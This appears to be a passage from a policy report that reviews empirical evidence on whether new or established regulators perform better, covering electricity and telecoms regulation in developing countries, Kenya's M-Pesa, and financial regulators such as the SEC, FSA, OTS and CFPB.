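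### What the age variable measures

The biggest difficulty in comparing new and established institutions is that Cubbin and Stern's "age of regulator" covers ministries too. Once a country had an electricity law, they counted whichever body applied it as the regulator, and they mostly measured its age from the year the law passed. An electricity law was in force in 31% of the country-years in their data, but a separate regulator existed in only 21%. So in about a third of the years that counted towards a regulator's age, the regulator was a ministry.

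The variable may therefore measure the age of the legal regime rather than the age of the regulator, in which case an old ministry with a ten-year-old law might have done as well as a ten-year-old agency. Two other results fit this reading. When Cubbin and Stern tested the four features one at a time, the law had a larger effect (about 20%) than a separate regulator (about 11%), although the features usually arrived together, so their separate effects are hard to estimate. Once they included age, the 0-to-4 score no longer had any detectable effect.

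Using generating capacity as the outcome creates another problem, because power stations accumulate. Suppose a country's capacity would stay at 100 megawatts without a regulator, and the regulator attracts an extra 4 megawatts a year from the day it opens. Capacity is then 4% higher after one year, 12% higher after three and 40% higher after ten. The benefit grows every year even though the regulator never gets better at its job. Construction would also delay the first gains, so a competent new regulator could look useless for several years.

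A country's regulator is most experienced in the latest years of the country's data, when generating capacity might have been higher anyway. Adding a general time trend to the basic model roughly halved the estimated effect of the regulation score. The score remained significant in a model that also included the previous year's generating capacity, but the 2004 paper does not report the same test for the regulator's age.

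There were also few old agencies to study. By 2001, 17 of the 28 countries had a separate regulator, but eight of those regulators were less than three years old. Only five were at least ten years old, so conclusions about separate regulators after their first decade are based on those five.

Countries also did not adopt these reforms at random. A government that creates a regulator early may also be unusually committed to paying investors fairly, and its power sector might have grown without the regulator. Giving each country its own baseline removes permanent differences of this kind, but not the effect of a change in attitude that led to both the regulator and the investment. Cubbin and Stern (2006) found that the results held after correcting for this problem and for political risk, which makes it more credible that regulation caused the growth.

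The evidence for the proposed mechanism is weaker. If a regulator's growing reputation reassures investors, private investment should rise as the regulator ages. Cubbin and Stern found no effect of either age or the regulation score on private investment in nine Latin American countries, but their test used only 99 observations and could have missed a real effect. They also found no reduction in the electricity lost in transmission and distribution. More power stations are useful in a country with blackouts, but regulation also aims for reliable supply, fair prices and low waste.

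Andres, Guasch and Lopez Azumendi (2008), in *Regulatory Governance and Sector Performance*, measured several of these goals at 216 electricity companies in Latin America and the Caribbean. At first, power cuts became about 9% shorter and 9% less frequent with each year of the regulator's age. The improvement then slowed, and their coefficients imply that it stopped after about twelve years, close to the timescale in the 28-country study. Household electricity prices rose by 2.6% a year, which helped companies cover their costs.

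This is useful support because it involves a different outcome. But the models for power cuts didn't include a general trend, so any steady improvement in the region's networks would look like an effect of growing regulatory experience. The model for labour productivity did include a separate trend for each company, but its coefficient for regulatory experience is negative in the table, although the text reports that productivity rose by 1.4% for each year of experience.

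### Regulators that made little difference

*Electricity Sector Reform in Developing Countries* (Zhang, Kirkpatrick and Parker, 2002) examined 51 countries from 1985 to 2000 and found that an independent regulator had no statistically significant effect by itself. Countries that had both a regulator and privatised electricity companies generated more power, had more generating capacity and got more output per worker. Competition seemed to help whether or not a country had made the other reforms.

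The order of reforms may also matter. *Competition, Regulation and Privatisation of Electricity Generation in Developing Countries* (2004) found that countries generated more electricity and had more generating capacity when they set up a regulator before they privatised. This may be because the regulator had time to learn before it faced powerful private companies, but governments that set up a regulator first might also plan their reforms more carefully and do better for other reasons.

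These results don't directly contradict the 28-country study. A model that records only whether a regulator exists averages its weak early years with its stronger later ones. If most of the regulators are young, the average effect could be close to zero even though each will eventually be useful. *Regulation, industry structure and performance in the electricity supply industry*, a study of 19 wealthy countries, similarly concluded that new legal rules may be slow to change how companies behave.

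Politics can also prevent a regulator from benefiting from experience. Imam, Jamasb and Llorca (2019), in *Political Economy of Reform and Regulation in the Electricity Sector*, studied 45 countries in sub-Saharan Africa from 2000 to 2015. Under right-wing governments, independent regulators increased generating capacity but had no significant effect on the share of people with access to electricity. Under left-wing governments, they reduced both. Imam and colleagues favour the explanation that governments interfere with regulators because they want cheap power for social reasons. In Uganda, for example, members of parliament questioned the electricity regulator over price increases, and the police investigated it.

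Of the 36 African regulators on that study's list, 28 opened in 2000 or later, so its results are mostly about young agencies. They suggest that the years before a regulator has earned a reputation are risky as well as unproductive. A new regulator may need a government willing to leave it alone long enough for it to become competent.

### Public agencies in Europe

Outside the electricity sector, *The role of agencification in achieving value-for-money in public spending* (Cingolani and Fazekas, 2019) tested the effect of experience on savings in government purchasing. "Agencification" means giving a public body more freedom from its ministry. The study compared purchases by government agencies in Germany, Spain and the United Kingdom from 2006 to 2016 with those by ordinary central government bodies, matching each agency contract with a similar one from the same country and year. It measured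 savings as the percentage by which the winning bid undercut the government's reference price.

| Time since the agency gained its autonomy | Savings by agencies | Savings on matched contracts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 6 years | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.0 points |
| 6 years or more | 11.9% | 6.7% | 5.2 points |

Both differences are statistically significant, and the older agencies' advantage is more than twice as large as the other difference. Contracts respond faster than power stations do, so construction delays can't explain this pattern.

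Differences between countries might explain the older agencies' larger gain, however. The comparison by age combines all three countries, but savings rose by 7.3 points in Spain, while the changes in Germany and the United Kingdom were too small to distinguish from zero. If savings rose by 7.3 points in Spain and not at all elsewhere, a younger group with 27% of its contracts in Spain would show a 2-point gain, and an older group with 71% would show a 5.2-point gain, even though no agency had improved with age. Matching contracts within countries doesn't solve this, because it corrects for differences in starting levels but not for differences in effects.

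Spain also closed or reabsorbed many of its new agencies, some after only a few years, so its older agencies are partly just the ones that survived. These agencies were buying goods and services, which is far simpler to judge than regulating a technology. Many had existed before they gained autonomy, so their "age" often measures how long they had been independent rather than how long their staff had worked together.

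Following the same agencies over time avoids some of these problems. Cingolani and Fazekas describe a study by Aidan Vining, Claude Laurin and David Weimer (2015) that tracked 13 Québec agencies for ten years. The agencies became more efficient, but the gains shrank each year and eventually levelled off. This is a small sample from one province, but the pattern resembles the one in electricity.

### Does experience carry over to a new technology?

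All these studies measure experience in one kind of work. An established regulator that takes on a new technology has experience in a different kind of work, so its advantage depends on how much of that experience carries over. The electricity studies don't measure this, because none of them tracks a regulator that moved into a different field.

Some skills probably carry over from one field to another, such as writing decisions that survive an appeal, running a public consultation and protecting commercial secrets. Technical knowledge is more specific. An engineer who can tell whether a power company is exaggerating its costs has no particular insight into fertility treatment. Reputation may be specific too. Investors who trust a regulator to set fair electricity prices have learned little about whether it can judge the safety of a medical device.

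Evidence from manufacturing suggests that even closely related experience carries over only in part. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard, 2000) examines the production of Lockheed's TriStar airliner. Workers needed less time per aircraft as they gained experience, but some of that knowledge faded, and only part of it carried over to a later version of the plane. Regulation differs from manufacturing, and written precedents may last longer than production skills, but it would be surprising if experience carried over more completely between two unrelated technologies.

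The 15-year curve from electricity gives a rough estimate of how much partial transfer would help. If an established regulator's past work were equivalent to three years of direct experience with the new technology, it would start with 36% of the maximum benefit, while a new body would start with none. After three years the established regulator would have 64% and the new body 36%. After ten years they would have 98% and 89%, so the gap would have narrowed from 36 percentage points to 9.

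That assumes both bodies learn at the same speed. If old routines made the established regulator learn half as fast, the new body would catch up after six years and then move ahead. The choice between them therefore depends partly on when the worst harm is likely. The established regulator's head start matters a lot if serious accidents could happen within two or three years, and much less if the main problems are a decade away.

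## Did new telecoms regulators help poorer countries leapfrog?

The electricity studies counted old ministries as regulators once a new law had passed. Telecoms research allows a cleaner comparison between countries where a ministry kept control of the telephone network and countries that founded a separate regulator. It also bears on leapfrogging, which means skipping an older technology or institution and adopting a newer one directly. Many poorer countries took up mobile phones without finishing a fixed network, and many moved from ministerial control to a new regulator within a few years.

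New regulators seem to have helped most where the government had sold the telephone company. There is less evidence that they caused mobile phones to spread. In Kenya, the best-known case of leapfrogging, the central bank, then forty years old, made the most important decision.

### When the telephone company regulated itself

Developing countries nationalised many private telephone companies in the 1950s and 1960s, as Noll (1999) describes in *Telecommunications Reform in Developing Countries*. This typically created a state monopoly that regulated itself or answered to a ministry. According to Estache, Goicoechea and Manacorda (2006), in *Telecommunications Reform and Performance*, governments often set telephone prices to raise revenue. Service was poor, and many people who would have paid far more for a line could not get one. In 1981 Africa had 0.8 telephones per 100 people and Latin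 America had 5.5, while the United States had 83.7.

A ministry in this position had something like a dual mandate to promote an industry and regulate it. If it licensed a competitor, its own company would lose customers.

Separate regulators spread quickly in the 1990s, with encouragement from the World Bank. Estache and colleagues found that the share of developing countries with a separate regulator rose from 5% in 1990 to 65% in 2003. Over the same period, the share with some private ownership of the fixed-line company rose from 9% to 53%.

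### Licences, spectrum and interconnection

A regulator affects callers mainly by licensing companies, allocating radio spectrum, and setting the terms of interconnection, the linking of one company's network to another's.

Licensing determines how many companies can compete and when. Governments often promised the buyer of a state telephone company several years without competition. Wallsten (2000) points out that this exclusivity may raise the sale price but delay better service. Estache and colleagues summarise Wallsten's later work on 32 privatised companies from 28 countries, which linked exclusivity to lower network investment, fewer payphones and fewer mobile subscribers.

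Mobile operators also need spectrum. Two networks that use the same frequencies in the same place interfere with each other, so someone has to divide the frequencies between them. A regulator can license a new company and still block competition by giving it too little spectrum to serve many customers.

Interconnection is less visible, but *The WTO Agreement and Telecommunication Policy Reforms* lists it among the fundamentals of reform. A small example shows why. Suppose a new company has 5% of a country's subscribers, who call other people at random, so 95% of their calls go to the old company's customers. Each company spends 4 cents on every minute its own customers call. The old company also charges the new one 8 cents a minute to complete calls, and pays nothing for calls in the other direction. The new company's average cost is then

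4 + 0.95 × 8 = 11.6 cents a minute.

If the old company sells calls at 10 cents, the new one can't match it without losing money, even though the two are equally efficient. A regulator could cut the charge to 1 cent, lowering the new company's cost to 4.95 cents. Or it could make the old company pay the same 8 cents for calls in the other direction. If people call at random, equal numbers of calls go each way, so the payments would cancel out.

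A ministry could make the same decisions, but a ministry that owns the old company profits from the high charge.

### Privatisation with and without a regulator

*An Empirical Analysis of Competition, Privatization, and Regulation* (Wallsten 1999; journal version 2001) was the first statistical test of these reforms in developing countries. It covers 30 countries in Africa and Latin America from 1984 to 1997, gives each country its own baseline, and controls for worldwide trends, income and several other factors. It measures competition by the number of mobile operators not owned by the main telephone company.

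The table shows the change that went with privatisation, depending on whether the country also had a separate regulator.

| | Average in the data | Privatisation without a separate regulator | Privatisation with a separate regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed lines per 100 people | 4.45 | −1.45 | −0.21 |
| Connection capacity per 100 people | 5.30 | −1.48 | +0.09 |
| Payphones per million people | 816 | −220 | +648 |

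Privatisation without a regulator was associated with a loss of fixed lines equal to about a third of the average, but most of that loss disappeared where there was a regulator. For lines and capacity, regulators seem to have prevented harm more than they produced gains. The number of payphones did increase, which may have helped people too poor to have a telephone at home.

In countries that had not privatised, a separate regulator made no detectable difference to the number of phone lines. Competition had a more consistent effect. Each competing mobile operator was associated with about 0.25 more fixed lines per 100 people and a reduction of about one US cent in the price of a three-minute local call, which averaged seven cents.

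The poor results of privatisation alone have two plausible explanations. A private monopoly may earn more by charging high prices to few customers than by extending its network. Or governments may have sold the companies that were already doing worst, which would make privatisation look harmful even if it wasn't. Wallsten could not distinguish between these explanations. He also cautioned that having a separate regulator probably indicates a government's general willingness to reform, so the results may not show what the regulator itself achieved.

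### Does it help to found the regulator first?

In the early 1990s many Western advisers told governments in Eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union to privatise quickly, expecting suitable institutions to develop afterwards. In *Does sequencing matter?*, Wallsten (2002) tested the opposite order in telecoms. Countries that set up a regulator before they privatised had more telecoms investment, more fixed lines and more mobile subscriptions than countries that did not. Investors also paid more for telephone companies in those countries. The published version, *Of Carts and Horses* (Wallsten 2003), reached the same conclusions about investment, telephone subscriptions and sale prices, using data on 200 countries from 1985 to 1999.

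Wallsten suggests that investors demand a higher return when they don't know what the rules will be. An investor who expects a company to earn $100 million a year indefinitely, and wants a 10% return, would pay $1 billion for it. If unclear rules raise the required return to 15%, the company is worth about $667 million. A government that founds a regulator before selling the company could therefore gain from both a higher sale price and later investment.

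However, the sale price is an ambiguous measure of good regulation, because investors will also pay more for a company if they expect a lenient regulator or a long monopoly. Increases in investment and subscribers are better evidence.

But even these results may partly reflect how well the telephone company was already doing. Cambini, Ezzat and Staropoli (2017), in *Do reforms sequences matter for telecom sector performance?*, repeat a warning from Wallsten's 2003 article that a government may rush to sell a failing company, while a government with a better company has time to set up a regulator.

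### Studies that find a weaker effect

Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2008), in *The determinants and impact of telecommunications reforms in developing countries*, examined 86 countries from 1985 to 1999. They tried to separate the effect of reforms on telephone service from the effect of service on reforms by predicting each reform from earlier values of the variables, which later events could not have influenced.

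In the simpler model, founding a regulator was associated with about 2% more fixed lines two years later, a result of borderline statistical significance. Allowing for influence in both directions raised the estimate to about 4% but made it too imprecise to distinguish from zero. This is weak evidence for a benefit, but it isn't evidence that regulators were useless, because the second estimate is compatible with a gain of 9% as well as with no gain.

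The study also shows why simple comparisons of countries can understate or overstate the effect of regulators. Governments were more likely to found a regulator when fixed lines had been growing slowly, which would make regulators look less effective than they were. They were also more likely to found one when their courts, civil service and other institutions were improving, which would make regulators look more effective than they were.

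Competition in digital mobile services was associated with about 2% more fixed lines two years later, though this result too was only weakly significant. Competition in older analogue mobile services was associated with slightly fewer. In a revised version of the paper, Gasmi and Recuero Virto (2009) explain that a digital network could connect up to four times as many users as an analogue one with the same spectrum. Governments commonly licensed two to five digital operators but only one analogue operator, often the existing telephone company. The digital result may therefore reflect stronger competition as well as better technology.

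Wallsten found that privatisation by itself was associated with fewer phone lines, while Gasmi and Recuero Virto found that it was associated with more. If governments tended to sell failing companies, that could explain much of the negative association in Wallsten's study.

A larger study by Estache and colleagues covered 204 developed and developing countries from 1990 to 2003. Countries with a separate regulator had cheaper local calls and more lines per employee, but not significantly more subscribers. These countries also reported more telephone faults, though better record-keeping could explain that.

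The same authors give average numbers of telephone subscribers per 1,000 people in developing countries in 2003.

| | State-owned telephone company | Some private ownership |
|---|---|---|
| No separate regulator | 181 (16 countries) | 226 (10 countries) |
| Separate regulator | 191 (30 countries) | 412 (46 countries) |

Where the state still owned the whole telecoms company, countries with a regulator had only 10 more subscribers per 1,000 people than countries without one. Where private investors owned part of the company, the difference was 186. These averages don't control for income, and richer countries may have been more likely to adopt both reforms. But the pattern resembles Wallsten's finding that a regulator mattered mainly after privatisation.

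### The Middle East and North Africa

Cambini and colleagues studied the order of reforms in 17 countries from 1995 to 2010. Where the regulator came before privatisation, countries had more fixed lines but also higher call prices. Where it came before competition, they had fewer fixed lines, and the order made no detectable difference to mobile subscriptions or prices.

The directions of these effects are more believable than their sizes. Taken literally, the main estimate implies that founding the regulator before privatising multiplies the number of fixed lines by about 200. A simpler model in the same paper is more plausible. In that model, privatisation alone was associated with about half as many lines, and having the regulator first cancelled the loss. Only four countries (Bahrain, Qatar, Sudan and the United Arab Emirates) privatised before they had a regulator, and the study doesn't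 give each country its own baseline. Lasting differences between these four and the rest could therefore be mistaken for effects of whether the regulator or privatisation came first.

Where countries created a regulator before introducing competition, the authors attribute the loss of fixed lines to the old telephone company's capture of the regulator. This could be the soft capture that Agrell and Gautier describe, in which a regulator relies on a firm's information. But people may also have given up fixed lines because mobile competition gave them a better alternative, in which case the loss would be a sign of progress. By 2010, ten of the 17 countries had more mobile subscriptions than people.

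### What could reconcile the results

The studies disagree partly because they measure a regulator's effect differently. When Wallsten estimated one average effect for all countries, he found that having a regulator made no significant difference to the number of phone lines. He found a benefit only when he allowed the effect to depend on privatisation. Gasmi and Recuero Virto estimated a single average effect, so they could have missed a benefit limited to countries that had privatised.

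The regulators were also very young. In developing countries that founded a telecoms regulator between 1991 and 2003, the average founding year was 1998. Wallsten's first study ends in 1997 and Gasmi and Recuero Virto's in 1999, so most of the regulators in both were in their first few years. Electricity regulators brought little measurable benefit at that age.

The regulators described as "separate" also varied widely. Some had money and real authority, while others had little more than their own name and office. Estache and colleagues mention Wallsten's point that regulators may exaggerate their independence when they report it. Studies that count weak agencies as independent will tend to underestimate what a strong one can do.

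Even the favourable results do not show that the new regulators did better because they were new. Most of them replaced a ministry that had an interest in the old telephone company. The benefit may have come from ending that conflict of interest, and an established body with no stake in the company, such as a competition authority, might have done as well. None of these studies tests that alternative.

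### How much credit do regulators deserve for mobile phones?

A mobile network is much cheaper to extend than a fixed one, because one mast can serve many customers without a wire to each home. But mobile service was at first too expensive for most people, and it became widespread only after prices fell. In Ghana in 1999, one operator's cheapest plan cost $300 a year before extra calls, while average income was below $400.

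The evidence on how much regulators helped is mixed. Wallsten's 2002 study linked founding a regulator before privatisation to more mobile subscriptions. In their basic model, Cambini and colleagues found almost twice as many mobile subscriptions where a separate regulator existed, but the result was only weakly significant. Competition clearly lowered mobile prices in that model. The larger study by Estache and colleagues found no significant effect of a regulator on total subscribers.

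The effects of regulators are hard to separate from those of competition, because a regulator may help mainly by licensing competitors. Suppose a regulator licenses two new mobile companies and subscriptions double as a result. A researcher who holds the number of companies constant will attribute the whole increase to competition. But attributing every new company to the regulator would also be wrong, because ministries issued mobile licences too.

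Mobile phones spread in Somalia even though the country had no working national telecoms regulator for more than two decades after its central government collapsed in 1991. Several private companies competed, but their networks often didn't connect, so many customers carried several SIM cards to call people on different networks. This suggests that cheap technology and competition can create mobile service without a regulator, but may leave problems such as interconnection unsolved.

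Countries leapfrog more slowly in institutions than in technology. By 2003, 65% of developing countries had a separate telecoms regulator, compared with 57% of developed ones. But a new regulator still has to learn how to set an interconnection charge and defend it in court, whereas a new mast can carry calls the day engineers switch it on.

### Who let M-Pesa start?

M-Pesa is a mobile money service that the Kenyan phone company Safaricom launched in 2007. A customer hands cash to an agent, often a shopkeeper, and receives an electronic balance on their phone. They can send money by text message to another person, who collects cash from an agent elsewhere. M-Pesa let people skip bank branches as well as fixed telephone lines.

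| Date | Decision-maker | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Government, under a 1998 law | Split up the state posts and telephone monopoly and opened the Communications Commission of Kenya |
| 2000 | Communications Commission | Licensed a second mobile operator to compete with Safaricom |
| February 2007 | Central Bank of Kenya | Told Safaricom that it did not object to M-Pesa |
| January 2009 | Finance ministry and Central Bank | Declared the service safe after a review |
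| 2011 | Parliament | Passed a law on payment systems |
| 2014 | Finance ministry and Central Bank | Brought in detailed rules under that law |

Kenya's new telecoms regulator helped to create the country's mobile market. Kenya had tens of thousands of mobile subscriptions when the regulator opened and roughly ten million by 2007. Cheaper phones and networks would have produced some of this growth anyway. The regulator also didn't have to decide whether a phone company could safely hold people's money.

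That decision fell to the Central Bank, which had opened in 1966. Safaricom approached it in 2006, after a trial that the British government helped fund. The main legal question was whether M-Pesa was a bank. Under Kenyan law, banking involved taking deposits and lending or investing them. Safaricom proposed to keep customers' money in a trust account at a commercial bank and not lend it. The Central Bank's lawyers concluded that this was not banking, and the Central Bank let the service start on conditions that included safeguards against money laundering.

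The Central Bank, an established regulator, could easily have followed its usual routine and demanded a banking licence, which would probably have stopped M-Pesa's launch. Instead, it used its general responsibility for payment systems to make an exception, against the interests of the banks it already supervised. Banks lobbied against M-Pesa, and in December 2008, when the service had about five million customers, the acting finance minister ordered a review. The review found the service safe, and M-Pesa continued.

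The Central Bank answered within about six months, but formal oversight came much later. Parliament passed the payments law more than four years after the launch, and the detailed rules took nearly three years more. Until then, customers depended largely on the trust arrangement and the conditions the Central Bank had set for one company.

The delay also gave Safaricom time to build a dominant position. It stopped its agents from working for competing services until 2014, when the Competition Authority of Kenya intervened. Customers of different mobile money services could not send money directly between their accounts until 2018.

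Unlike Kenya's central bank, Nigeria's did not allow phone companies to lead mobile money services under its 2009 framework, and it opened a route for their subsidiaries only in 2018. Mobile money grew much more slowly in Nigeria than in Kenya. Both central banks were founded decades before mobile money existed, so age can't explain their different choices.

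## Have new financial regulators done better than established ones?

Kenya's central bank let M-Pesa start without a new agency, but other governments have responded to financial crises by creating one. The results do not consistently favour new or established regulators. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) gained the industry's cooperation within about a year of opening. Britain's Financial Services Authority (FSA) was about ten years old when it failed to see how fragile two large banks had become, and an older American regulator failed in the same crisis. The closest thing to a fair test, from the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), suggests that a new body can change how banks behave soon after it opens, at least while politicians support it.

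| New body | Founding problem | What it replaced or joined | Main powers | Funding | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC (1934) | The 1929 crash and market manipulation | Took over the Federal Trade Commission's securities work | Disclosure rules, oversight of exchanges | Annual budget from Congress | Still operating |
| FSA (1997) | Bank failures and mis-sold pensions under divided supervision | Replaced nine regulators | Licences, supervision, fines | Fees from firms | Split in two in 2013 |
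| CFPB (2011) | Abusive lending before the 2008 crisis | Took over duties that seven agencies had shared | Rules, examinations, enforcement | Federal Reserve, up to a cap | Operating in 2026 with fewer staff |
| Dubai's Virtual Assets Regulatory Authority (2022) | A growing crypto trade with no law of its own | Joined the financial regulators of the United Arab Emirates | Licences, rules, fines | Fees and government money | Still operating |

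### How the SEC recruited helpers

Congress created the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) in June 1934 to regulate the stock exchanges. It could have given the job to an established regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which was already enforcing a 1933 law on new share issues. James Landis, an FTC commissioner who oversaw the drafting of the stock exchange law, had expected the FTC to enforce that law too, according to the SEC Historical Society's *431 Days*. Three of the SEC's first five commissioners, including Landis, came from the FTC, so the SEC was partly a successor to the FTC.

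The SEC needed the trust of both financiers who detested President Roosevelt and voters who detested financiers, according to *Financial History* (2023). Thomas McCraw's *Prophets of Regulation* (1984) explains how the SEC gained standing by giving private groups a reason to help it. Companies that sold shares to the public had to publish accounts certified by an independent accountant. This gave accountants more work and more authority over their clients, but also made them legally liable for misleading statements. They therefore had a strong reason to catch errors before the accounts reached the SEC, whose small staff could never have checked every company's books. James Landis, an early SEC chairman, told a meeting of New York accountants, "We need you as you need us," according to the SEC Historical Society, which cites McCraw.

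The SEC used the stock exchanges in a similar way. The New York Stock Exchange had refused President Hoover's request to ban pools, in which groups of traders worked together to move a share's price. The 1934 law required exchanges to register with the SEC and discipline their own members under its oversight. The SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience* attributes this compromise to practicality, since few in Congress seriously considered having government officials supervise the exchanges day to day.

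The SEC's early results were encouraging. Many companies had stopped issuing securities after the 1933 law, partly in protest. The SEC introduced a simpler registration form in January 1935, and in March the meat packer Swift used it for a $43 million bond issue. Other large companies soon followed.

But cooperation also made the SEC too lenient at first. When two commissioners wanted a power company to rewrite a statement they considered deceptive, the majority asked only for a clarifying footnote. Time's *Intellectual on the Spot* complained that Landis, the second chairman, had let Wall Street regulate itself while the old guard around Richard Whitney still dominated the New York exchange. In 1938 Whitney, a former president of the exchange, went to prison for embezzlement. The SEC's third chairman, William O. Douglas, used the scandal to push the exchange into reorganising under a salaried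 president. The SEC could recover from its early leniency because it had delegated authority to the exchanges without giving it up.

Whether investors benefited is harder to establish. In 1964 Stigler compared new share issues from the 1920s with issues from 1949 to 1955 and found that the later issues performed little better relative to the market. In 1989 Carol Simon found that average returns on the New York exchange barely changed after the 1933 law, but that buyers of new companies' shares on smaller exchanges had been overpaying before it and did better afterwards. Returns also varied less, which suggests that investors had better information. Because the law took effect a year before the SEC opened, these studies test disclosure rules more than the new agency.

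The SEC did not always live up to its early reputation. In 2009 its inspector general reported that the SEC had received six substantial complaints about the fund manager Bernard Madoff since 1992 but had never properly checked whether his trades took place. The SEC was 74 years old when Madoff confessed to running one of the largest frauds in history.

### Was the FSA too young or too lenient?

In 1997 Britain's new Labour government announced that a single financial regulator would replace nine existing ones. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) took over bank supervision from the Bank of England in 1998 and received its full legal powers in December 2001. Many of its staff came from the old regulators, so it was also a successor body, though it had a new structure and operated under a new law.

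The FSA's first major failure was Northern Rock, a mortgage bank that had grown through short-term borrowing from other financial firms instead of relying on deposits. This borrowing dried up in August 2007, and the following month customers queued to withdraw their savings. About eighteen months earlier, an FSA panel had put the bank under its lightest form of supervision and lengthened the gap between major reviews from two years to three, according to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*.

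The FSA's internal auditors then examined its supervision of Northern Rock from January 2005 onwards. They found that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers about its vulnerable business model (4NI, *FSA Admits 'Failings' Over Northern Rock*, 2008). Nobody had kept records of some key meetings, and senior FSA managers had paid too little attention (*FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms*). The FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, accepted that the work had been below standard but said it was impossible to judge whether better supervision would have changed the outcome (quoted in Langton, *FSA moves to enhance supervision in wake of Northern Rock collapse*, 2008).

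Weak routines and poor oversight fit the liability of newness, but much older institutions also failed to deal with a related problem. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* found that in 2004 the Treasury, the Bank of England (then 310 years old) and the FSA had together identified gaps in their ability to handle a failing bank. They did some work on them but did not treat it as a priority.

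The Royal Bank of Scotland collapsed in October 2008, and the government put in £45.5 billion to rescue it. The Financial Services Authority concluded in *The failure of the Royal Bank of Scotland* (2011) that its supervisors had mostly followed its approach and that the approach was wrong. Its senior managers had deliberately given low priority to liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it, and had assigned too few people to supervising large banks.

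The FSA's chairman, Adair Turner, gave two main reasons in the foreword. Regulators around the world wrongly believed that financial markets were stable and that international capital rules would keep banks safe, and British politicians wanted a "light touch". In June 2005 Turner's predecessor, Callum McCarthy, wrote to Prime Minister Tony Blair to assure him that the FSA used only a fraction of the resources that US regulators applied to banks of similar size. Regulators usually complain about having too few staff, so McCarthy's reassurance suggests how strongly politicians favoured light regulation.

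The FSA had an interest in blaming politicians and a worldwide consensus, while the Conservative-led government that was abolishing it had an interest in blaming the FSA. In *Statement by the Financial Secretary to the Treasury, Mark Hoban MP*, Hoban blamed the FSA's design as well as its culture, and criticised senior Labour politicians for their part in the light-touch policy.

The FSA's behaviour after the crisis is better evidence than either side's explanation. From 2008 it assigned more and better-qualified people to large banks, and its fines more than tripled in three years. It was only slightly older and operated under the same basic law. A change in what politicians wanted explains such a quick turnaround better than growing maturity does, although the FSA had also learned from the crisis.

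One flaw did come from how the government designed the new regulator. The FSA was responsible both for keeping banks safe and for making sure they treated customers fairly, and in calm years it shifted its attention to the second task. More experience would not necessarily have fixed this. In 2013 Parliament replaced the FSA with two bodies, one for each task.

Australia also formed its Prudential Regulation Authority through a merger, in 1998. In March 2001 HIH, one of the country's largest insurers, collapsed with a shortfall of up to A$5.3 billion. A royal commission found in 2003 that the authority had missed warning signs and acted slowly but had not caused the collapse. The authority had lost many experienced insurance supervisors when it moved their work from Canberra to Sydney.

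No large Australian bank failed in 2008, when the authority was ten. The FSA was the same age when it missed the problems at Northern Rock. A strong economy and a government guarantee of deposits also helped Australia's banks. Still, the Australian case suggests that a merger does most harm in the first two or three years, which is also when the electricity studies found regulators least effective. By the time a regulator is ten, how strict the government wants it to be may matter more than how new it is.

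### An older regulator in the same crisis

The US Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS) oversaw savings banks, which Americans call thrifts. Congress created it in 1989 to replace the Federal Home Loan Bank Board, a regulator dating from 1932, after hundreds of thrifts had failed under the board. By the 2000s the OTS was an established regulator facing rapid growth in mortgages that let borrowers pay less than the interest they owed, so that their debts grew.

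Washington Mutual, the largest thrift, sold many of these loans. In September 2008 it became the largest bank failure in US history, with $307 billion in assets. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*, a 2011 report by a US Senate subcommittee, found that OTS examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank in about five years, but the agency took no formal enforcement action until 2008. The examiners' superiors didn't act on the problems they had found, whereas at Northern Rock the FSA's supervisors hadn't looked hard enough.

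Money is a likely explanation. The OTS was funded by fees from the thrifts it supervised, and Washington Mutual provided 12% to 15% of the OTS's revenue. The OTS director called the bank "my largest constituent" in an email. An American bank could also change regulators by changing its type of licence, as the mortgage lender Countrywide did in 2007 when it moved to the OTS. The FSA also relied on fees, but a British bank could not switch to a rival British regulator.

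The OTS also shows how a successor agency can keep its predecessor's habits. In 2008 the Treasury's inspector general found that a senior OTS official had let IndyMac, another failing thrift, backdate an $18 million capital injection, which made the bank look healthier than it was. The same official had held a senior post at the old Bank Board when it failed to prevent the collapse of Lincoln Savings, one of the most notorious of the 1980s.

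Congress abolished the Office of Thrift Supervision in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Most of its work went to older bank regulators, while its consumer protection duties went to the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

### Did one new bureau do better than seven agencies?

Before the CFPB, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting financial consumers, according to *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026) by the GAO, Congress's audit office. Consumer protection was not the main task of any of these agencies, and it could conflict with their other work. For example, an unfair fee makes a bank more profitable, which can please a regulator whose job is to stop banks from failing.

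The CFPB took its first enforcement action in July 2012, two years after President Obama signed the Dodd-Frank Act and one year after the bureau opened. It ordered Capital One to refund about $140 million to credit card customers whom the bank's call centres had misled. The bureau had no permanent director until January 2012, which limited its power over lenders that weren't banks.

*Does CFPB Oversight Crimp Credit?* (Fuster, Plosser and Vickery, 2018, revised 2023) reports that the CFPB took 321 public enforcement actions from 2012 to 2022 and obtained about $16 billion for consumers, about $10.4 billion of it in the first four years. *Attorney General Ellison wins lawsuit requiring CFPB be fully funded* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026) puts the total at $21 billion over 15 years. The CFPB counts cancelled debts as well as refunds as relief. These totals don't show how much the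 older agencies would have recovered with the same budget and powers.

The study by Fuster and colleagues comes closer to answering that question. The CFPB supervises banks with more than $10 billion in assets, while smaller banks kept their old regulators, even for consumer protection. Fuster and colleagues compared lending above and below this threshold, before and after the CFPB opened, for banks with $1 billion to $25 billion in assets. The two groups faced the same consumer laws at the same time but had different supervisors, so this comes close to comparing a new regulator with established ones.

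The CFPB had little effect on the total amount of mortgage lending, but it changed who received the loans. Banks it supervised gave up 4.5 to 5.5 percentage points of the market for mortgages insured by the Federal Housing Administration, or 10% to 15% of their earlier share. These loans mostly go to lower-income and first-time buyers. The banks instead made more large loans to wealthier borrowers.

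Borrowers who did receive insured loans seem to have been treated better when they fell behind on payments. Loans that were 60 days overdue became 16% more likely to avoid reaching 90 days. The CFPB had no detectable effect on how many borrowers fell behind in the first place, which suggests that banks were handling struggling borrowers more carefully rather than just lending to safer people.

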